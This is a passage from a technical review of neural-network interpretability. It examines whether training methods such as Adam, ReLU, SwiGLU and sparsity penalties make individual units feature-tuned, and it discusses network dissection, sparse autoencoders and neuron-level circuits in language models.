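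The effect shows up in the residual stream, whose axes have no special role in the architecture. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. The researchers also calculated the kurtosis across coordinates for each token. If features pointed in random directions, the excess kurtosis would be about zero, but it was far higher. When they randomly rotated the activity, it fell to almost exactly zero.

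Elhage and colleagues ruled out two other causes. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the extreme values. Rounding errors could also favor the original axes, but rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. The loss was essentially the same, but the extreme values disappeared from the residual stream and appeared in the rotated axes in which the layers store their weights, which are the axes Adam uses. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the likely cause but did not claim to have proved it.

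Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories with Adam and with SGD with momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. This is strong evidence that Adam creates the special axes, at least in small models.

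High kurtosis in the residual stream is weak evidence that Adam creates feature-tuned coordinates, because a single extreme coordinate is enough to produce it. If one of 1,280 coordinates has the value 20 and the others follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the excess kurtosis is about 71, even if the other 1,279 are random mixtures of features. Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that features align with the extreme coordinates, but they leave open how Adam would cause this. Residual stream coordinates are also not MLP units, and neither experiment tested whether Adam affects how MLP units are tuned.

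Some recent language models are trained with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. If the gradient rotates, Muon's step rotates with it, so Muon should not create special axes the way Adam can. But developers often still use Adam for the token embeddings, which write directly to the residual stream.

### Models with gated activations

The low percentages in T5 and Nemotron depend on ReLU, which most current language models don't use. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU instead. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) reports that these smooth gates perform better but produce no exact zeros. It also cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the smooth function in trained models with ReLU and continued training. Gated layers ended up much less sparse than ungated ones, so gated models aren't simply as sparse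 as T5 with small nonzero values in place of zeros.

When activities are not exactly zero, we can still measure how many a model could do without. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest activities to zero and found the largest share they could remove while keeping 99 percent of the model's accuracy on a set of question-answering and language tasks. They measured this share separately for the input to the MLP layers, the output of the gates and the units' final activities.

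| Model | Removable inputs (%) | Removable gate outputs (%) | Removable unit activities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 29 | 23 | 50 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 51 | 53 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 37 | 28 | 52 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 54 | 40 | 66 |

Szatkowski and colleagues call this functional sparsity and regard it as a universal property of language models. Larger models generally tolerated more removal, though Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters was an exception at 72 percent. Instruction tuning, which trains a finished model to follow requests, raised the share that the largest Gemma model tolerated losing from 74 to 84 percent.

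A model that tolerates losing the smaller half of a layer's activities may well have a dense code. If the activities followed a Gaussian distribution, which is not sparse, the smaller half would contain only 7 percent of the squared length of the activity vector. The inputs in the table support this reading. They come from the residual stream without passing through a unit-by-unit nonlinearity, yet models could often tolerate losing as large a share of them as of the gate outputs.

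Units' final activities tolerate the most removal, perhaps partly because a SwiGLU unit multiplies two numbers. The product of two independent Gaussian variables has an excess kurtosis of 6, so it is often small and occasionally large even if neither factor is sparse. The 74 percent in the largest Gemma model probably reflects more than this, but it isn't comparable with the 92.7 percent of exact zeros in Nemotron.

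Mixture-of-experts models have exact sparsity because the router leaves most experts unused for any given token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, or about 6 percent. Szatkowski and colleagues found that units within each expert can also be removed to about the same extent as units in ordinary models before performance suffers.

### Why sparse units can still be mixed

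Sparse activity is easy to produce without any features. A unit with random input weights and a threshold two standard deviations above its average summed input detects nothing in particular, but if that input is roughly Gaussian, the unit will be active on about 2.3 percent of inputs, close to the average in T5-Base. A layer of such units has sparse activity because of its thresholds, not because of what its units represent. Several of the mechanisms above, such as early gradients and input noise, similarly push units below their thresholds regardless of what the units respond to.

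Low activity also allows a unit to respond to several features. In the sample of 409,600 tokens from T5, a unit active on only 1 percent still responds to more than 4,000, enough for a wide variety of contexts. Training can favor such units when a network has too few to give each feature its own, as in superposition.

Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that sparsity that arises without an explicit constraint isn't enough to make units easy to interpret. Their models without TopK also used ReLU, so their activity was probably somewhat sparse too, yet their units were much harder to interpret than those of the TopK model, even at equal width. TopK strictly limits how many units can be active, so units must compete on every token, whereas the standard ingredients of training only make activity less common on average.

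The table compares the standard ingredients with the deliberate ones from earlier sections.

| Pressure | Present in standard training? | Effect on units |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | Yes | Puts no price on activity, but lowers it at the start |
| ReLU | Less common in current language models | Gives exact zeros and favors the unit axes |
| SwiGLU | In most current language models | Favors the unit axes but gives no exact zeros |
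| Weight decay | Yes | Removes weak units and rare features; slightly favors the unit axes |
| Gradient noise with large steps | Often | Fewer distinct active units in image classifiers; effect on tuning unclear |
| Dropout | Sometimes | Rewards backup copies; no preference for the unit axes |
| Input noise | Rarely in language models | Sparser activity with ReLU; effect on tuning untested |
| Adam | Yes | Extreme coordinates in the residual stream; effect on MLP units untested |
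| Expert routing | In many large models | Few active experts; somewhat more selective units |
| L1 penalty or TopK on activity | No | Sparse activity; more feature-tuned units if there are enough of them |
| Forced weight sparsity | No | Few connections per unit; less direct evidence of tuning |

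## How feature-tuned are units in ordinarily trained networks?

Several parts of standard training favor the unit axes, but none of them requires a unit to represent only one feature. One way to test what training produces is to rotate the activity of one layer in a trained network and check whether the new axes are as easy to interpret as the original ones.

### Rotating a trained layer

An earlier study had found single high-level units no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this claim on an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes such as kitchens and coasts. They used images in which people had labeled regions with objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, 1,197 concepts in all. For each unit $k$, they marked the regions $M_k$ where its activity was in its top 0.5 percent, and compared them with the regions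 $L_c$ that show concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum|M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum|M_k\cup L_c|}$$

A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this overlap exceeded 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer. The rotation destroyed no information, but the number of detected concepts fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports significant drops in two more AlexNets, trained on other image collections.

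The unit axes of these networks are therefore special, but the test is much weaker evidence that each unit has one meaning. If the two regions are equally large, an overlap score of 0.04 means they share only 8 percent of their area. The test also ignores all but the strongest activity, and it counts only one concept per unit even if several pass the threshold, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars could be labeled a cat detector.

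A random rotation is also a weak baseline, so the unit axes can beat it without being the best axes available. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) searched for the best rotation instead, using 16 sets of target features that included grammatical contrasts and ratings of how things look or feel. The best rotation matched the targets better than the models' own axes did. One shared rotation did about as well as 16 separate ones (on a test of grammar, for example, the alignment scores were 0.782 and 0.778), so each set of targets doesn't seem to need its own rotation. These models' features therefore seem to have a consistent set of axes with which the units only partly align.

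### Do different networks learn the same units?

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that unit axes are consistent between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. If the axes were arbitrary, two networks could represent the same information without any unit in one resembling a unit in the other. The researchers also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, two kinds of efficiency that efficient coding theories are about.

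*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers an explanation that requires no pressure for economy during training. Suppose the two ReLU units of one network receive the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and those of another receive $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_2-x_1)/\sqrt2$. Before the ReLU, a 45-degree rotation turns one network's activity into the other's. After the ReLU, the first network's outputs bend along the lines $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$, while the second's bend along the diagonals. A linear map can't move a bend, so the outputs are no longer linearly related. So if two networks are linearly related at two successive layers, the units whose bends matter to the next layer must match one to one, apart from scale.

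Yamins and Nayebi use this to prove that the share of matching units is at least $m/d$, where $d$ is the width of the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of nonlinear units the layer needs to support the task. If a task needs 300 units in a layer of 1,000, at least 30 percent of them match. The theorem explains how a hard task can make axes special, but the shared units need not be feature-tuned, since both networks could contain the same unit that responds to both cats and cars.

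When networks have too few units, they can mix features differently even if they have the same architecture and training data. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. The data had 64 features, each present 10 percent of the time. With 32 units, both autoencoders in a pair represented nearly all the features, but almost no unit in one had a feature mixture that correlated above 0.5 with that of any unit in the other.

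The theorem probably doesn't apply here, because two different 32-unit mixtures of 64 features are generally not linearly related. The result shows how mixing can hide shared features. A unit that combines $n$ independent features equally has a correlation of $1/\sqrt n$ with a unit that represents one of them, or 0.58 for three features. When Longon and colleagues replaced the units with those of sparse autoencoders, the match between the networks rose sharply for models with 16 or 32 units, but fell for models with eight, which had few features in common. They found similar increases in the deep layers of image classifiers, which suggests that ordinary units there mix features too.

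### Sparse coding applied to a network's activity

A sparse autoencoder applies Olshausen and Field's objective of 1996 to the activity of a trained network instead of to photographs. If $x$ is the activity vector of a layer, a common version minimizes

$$\Big\|x-\sum_i f_i\,d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|, \qquad f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The directions $d_i$ take the place of the basis functions, and the activities $f_i$ take the place of the coefficients. There are usually many more directions than dimensions in $x$, as in an overcomplete code.

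The autoencoder differs from the 1996 model mainly in how it finds the coefficients. Units in the 1996 model inhibit one another until the code settles, whereas each $f_i$ here comes from a single weighted sum of the input and doesn't depend on the other units' activities. In the earlier two-pixel example, the patterns were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. An encoder could give the third unit the response $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, which is correctly zero for (1, 0) and positive for (1, 1). But it would also be positive for (2, 0), where inhibition would leave only the first unit active.

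If a layer already had one rarely active feature per unit, we would expect a sparse autoencoder to learn directions along the unit axes. Olshausen and Field's algorithm similarly recovered single pixels from images of scattered pixels. Researchers train sparse autoencoders because they expect to find directions that don't line up with single units. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) support that expectation in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They measured how distinctly a unit's activity varies across labeled concepts in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. On five datasets, the sparse autoencoders' units separated the concepts better and were less polysemantic than the models' own units.

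The directions in a sparse autoencoder are an imperfect standard for judging a network's units. They reconstruct the network's activity only approximately, and an autoencoder may split one feature among several of its own units. An autoencoder unit for a general feature may also stay inactive when a more specific one responds instead. Comparisons with neurons also depend on which part of the network the neurons come from.

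### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier work on circuits compared sparse autoencoders with the wrong basis. A transformer's MLP layer computes activities $h$, one per unit, and then multiplies them by an output matrix to get $m = W_{\text{down}}h$. The earlier studies used the coordinates of $m$, but the architecture privileges only the axes of $h$.

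Arora and colleagues tested both on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 459,000 MLP units. The model is given an incomplete sentence such as "The parents" and should rank "are" above "is". Some sentences have a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, kept the highest-ranked units as the circuit, and evaluated it on 40 new pairs.

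To evaluate a circuit $C$, they replaced all activity outside it with its average over the dataset. They then measured $s(C)$, the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb. With $s(M)$ for the intact model and $s(\varnothing)$ for the model with everything replaced,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s(C)-s(\varnothing)}{s(M)-s(\varnothing)}$$

A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces $C$ with everything outside the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit contributes. If the right verb leads by 4 points in the intact model, 3.8 with the circuit alone, and 0 in the fully replaced model, faithfulness is 0.95.

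Circuits made of MLP activities were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. This is plausible because each unit adds its activity times a fixed pattern to $m$, and that pattern can extend over all 4,096 coordinates. To preserve the unit's effect, we need to keep one number before multiplying by the output matrix, but possibly thousands afterward.

Sparse autoencoders still had a slight advantage until Arora and colleagues changed how they ranked the units. Their first method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's importance from gradients at ten points between the two sentences of a pair. Its replacement, RelP, multiplies the change in a unit's activity by a single gradient, calculated as if each nonlinearity were a fixed multiplier. SiLU, for example, becomes the input times a constant. This simplification affects only the ranking, since the final evaluation uses the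 original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the sparse autoencoders. That number counts a neuron twice if it matters at two positions in the sentence.

The circuits are less sparse in their connections. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. The circuit for closing quotes in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model had nine connections, but it performed a different task.

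In a second experiment, they studied how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Of 257 neurons with a large effect, they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activity of a group up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

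### Why important neurons can still have several meanings

These experiments measure what a neuron does in one kind of sentence. A neuron that helps with plural subjects might respond just as strongly to chemical formulas, but the experiments would miss this because their test sentences contain no formulas.

Even under superposition, circuits for narrow tasks should be small. If a model has a million features spread evenly over 100,000 units, with ten units per feature, each unit serves 100 features. A task that involves 20 features needs at most 200 units, or 0.2 percent of the total. That circuit would be as small as the one for subject-verb agreement, even though each of its units would be highly polysemantic.

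The evaluation method also makes the task easier than it looks. Replacing activities with their averages preserves what the test sentences have in common, so the circuit mainly has to carry the difference between singular and plural. Two hundred neurons are a lot for one binary distinction, even though they are a small part of an 8-billion-parameter model. Some of them probably perform separate steps, such as detecting the noun or promoting a verb form, but others may share a feature.

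In Arora and colleagues' examples, a neuron's role can differ from its meaning. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". It helps produce the right answer here, but it clearly isn't a neuron for Austin. The 23 neurons were also hand-picked from the 257, and a language model wrote their descriptions.

Ordinary units do less well in tests on general text. Only about a third of them passed Elhage and colleagues' blinded test of strong activations, and Korznikov and colleagues' dense models scored between 0.57 and 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5. Arora and colleagues' result still removes one common argument for replacing neurons with sparse autoencoders. It shows that a computation can be described with as few neurons as autoencoder features, though this does not mean that each neuron has a single meaning.

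### Does selectivity help a network?

If feature-tuned units improved performance, training might favor them even without a sparseness term. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers to match the units of a reference network either as closely or as poorly as possible. Those trained to match closely were more accurate, whichever layer the researchers targeted. But the measure of matching also depends on what information the whole layer represents, so the more accurate networks may have benefited from learning the reference network's features, regardless of how those features aligned with individual units. The comparison also doesn't show whether either group did better than ordinarily trained networks.

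Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity directly. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average over the other classes. They subtracted $\alpha$ times the network's mean selectivity from the training loss, so a positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalizes it.

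In ResNet18, an image classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity ($\alpha = -1$) lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. Accuracy returned to its original level when selectivity fell to 0.12. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 without loss of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest strength tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ ResNet18 reached only about 25 percent.

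Penalizing class selectivity in single units could shift it into linear combinations of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. They also ruled out dead units as the cause of the damage from rewarding selectivity.

However, they varied selectivity for classes, which is different from tuning to a feature. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. The table gives the selectivity of four hypothetical units that respond equally to every class listed and not at all to the others.

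| The unit responds to | Classes that activate it | Class selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 1 | 1 |
| Two unrelated classes | 2 | 0.99 |
| Fur | 20 | 0.83 |
| Horizontal edges | 200 | 0 |

The edge detector is feature-tuned but scores 0, while the polysemantic unit in the second row scores 0.99. Rewarding class selectivity in every layer therefore discourages general-purpose features that many classes need, which may be why accuracy drops. The reward didn't produce a sparse code either, since most units were still active on at least 80 percent of inputs after accuracy had dropped. The experiment is good evidence that classifiers don't need class-selective units, but it doesn't show whether they benefit from units tuned to edges or fur.

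### Suppressing monosemantic units

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, propose that monosemantic units limit large models, and that suppressing them should improve performance. They were motivated by signs that such units are rarer and less important in larger models. Their measure of monosemanticity is

$$\phi = \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

where $z$ is a unit's current activity, $\bar z$ its average and $S^2$ its variance.

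When a unit has an unusually high $\phi$, the method replaces its activity with its average, so later layers can't use the actual signal. It also reverses the sign of the gradient, because otherwise training would push the unit to respond even more strongly to restore the missing signal. Two control methods pass on the same average, but one blocks the gradient and the other leaves its sign unchanged.

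On GLUE, a set of language tasks, the method raised the average score of the language model BERT from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 with tuned settings. The controls scored 79.6 and 79.8. For image classifiers, the gain without tuning was at most 0.2 percentage points, and the controls did nearly as well in most cases.

A loss of monosemanticity probably did not cause these gains. The main experiments suppressed only one unit per layer in each batch. In a separate check on an image classifier, each update reduced $\phi$ by an average of 0.013 percent, compared with 0.003 percent in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute the small change to a low learning rate.

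Like lifetime sparseness, the measure doesn't distinguish a unit tuned to one feature from a unit tuned to two, and it depends heavily on how often a unit responds. If a unit has an activity of 1 on 1 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest, $\phi$ is 99 whenever it responds, but a unit tuned to a single feature present in 10 percent of inputs scores only 9. The method therefore suppresses rare, strong responses, regardless of what they represent.

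*Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to training language models from scratch. It added a penalty on the 2 percent of activities with the highest $\phi$ in two middle layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, average accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by about one percentage point, or 1.7 to 2.3 percent of its original value. Dropout, the control, gave the same gain in the middle-sized model but a smaller one in the other two.

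Each model trained for only a tenth of the usual number of steps, and on one of the three tests, ARC-Challenge, every model scored below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. The penalty also acts on the output of whole transformer blocks, where there is less reason to expect monosemantic coordinates than among MLP units.

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) make the opposite recommendation. Using a measure based on each unit's input weights and bias, they found no consistent relation between monosemanticity and size in GPT-2 and related models. Two larger versions of GPT-2 scored higher than a medium one, but a still larger related model scored lower than all three. Wang and colleagues found a steady decline with size in Pythia, but they used a different measure, $\phi$, so the two results don't directly conflict.

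Yan and colleagues also found that training on human preferences raised their measure in the early layers of GPT-2. Llama models have no biases, so for those they used a second measure, which is high when different inputs produce activity vectors that point in different directions. Preference training raised this measure too, and adding a penalty on correlated activity further improved the results of that training. But rotating a layer's activity doesn't change the second measure, so the Llama results are no evidence that monosemantic units help.
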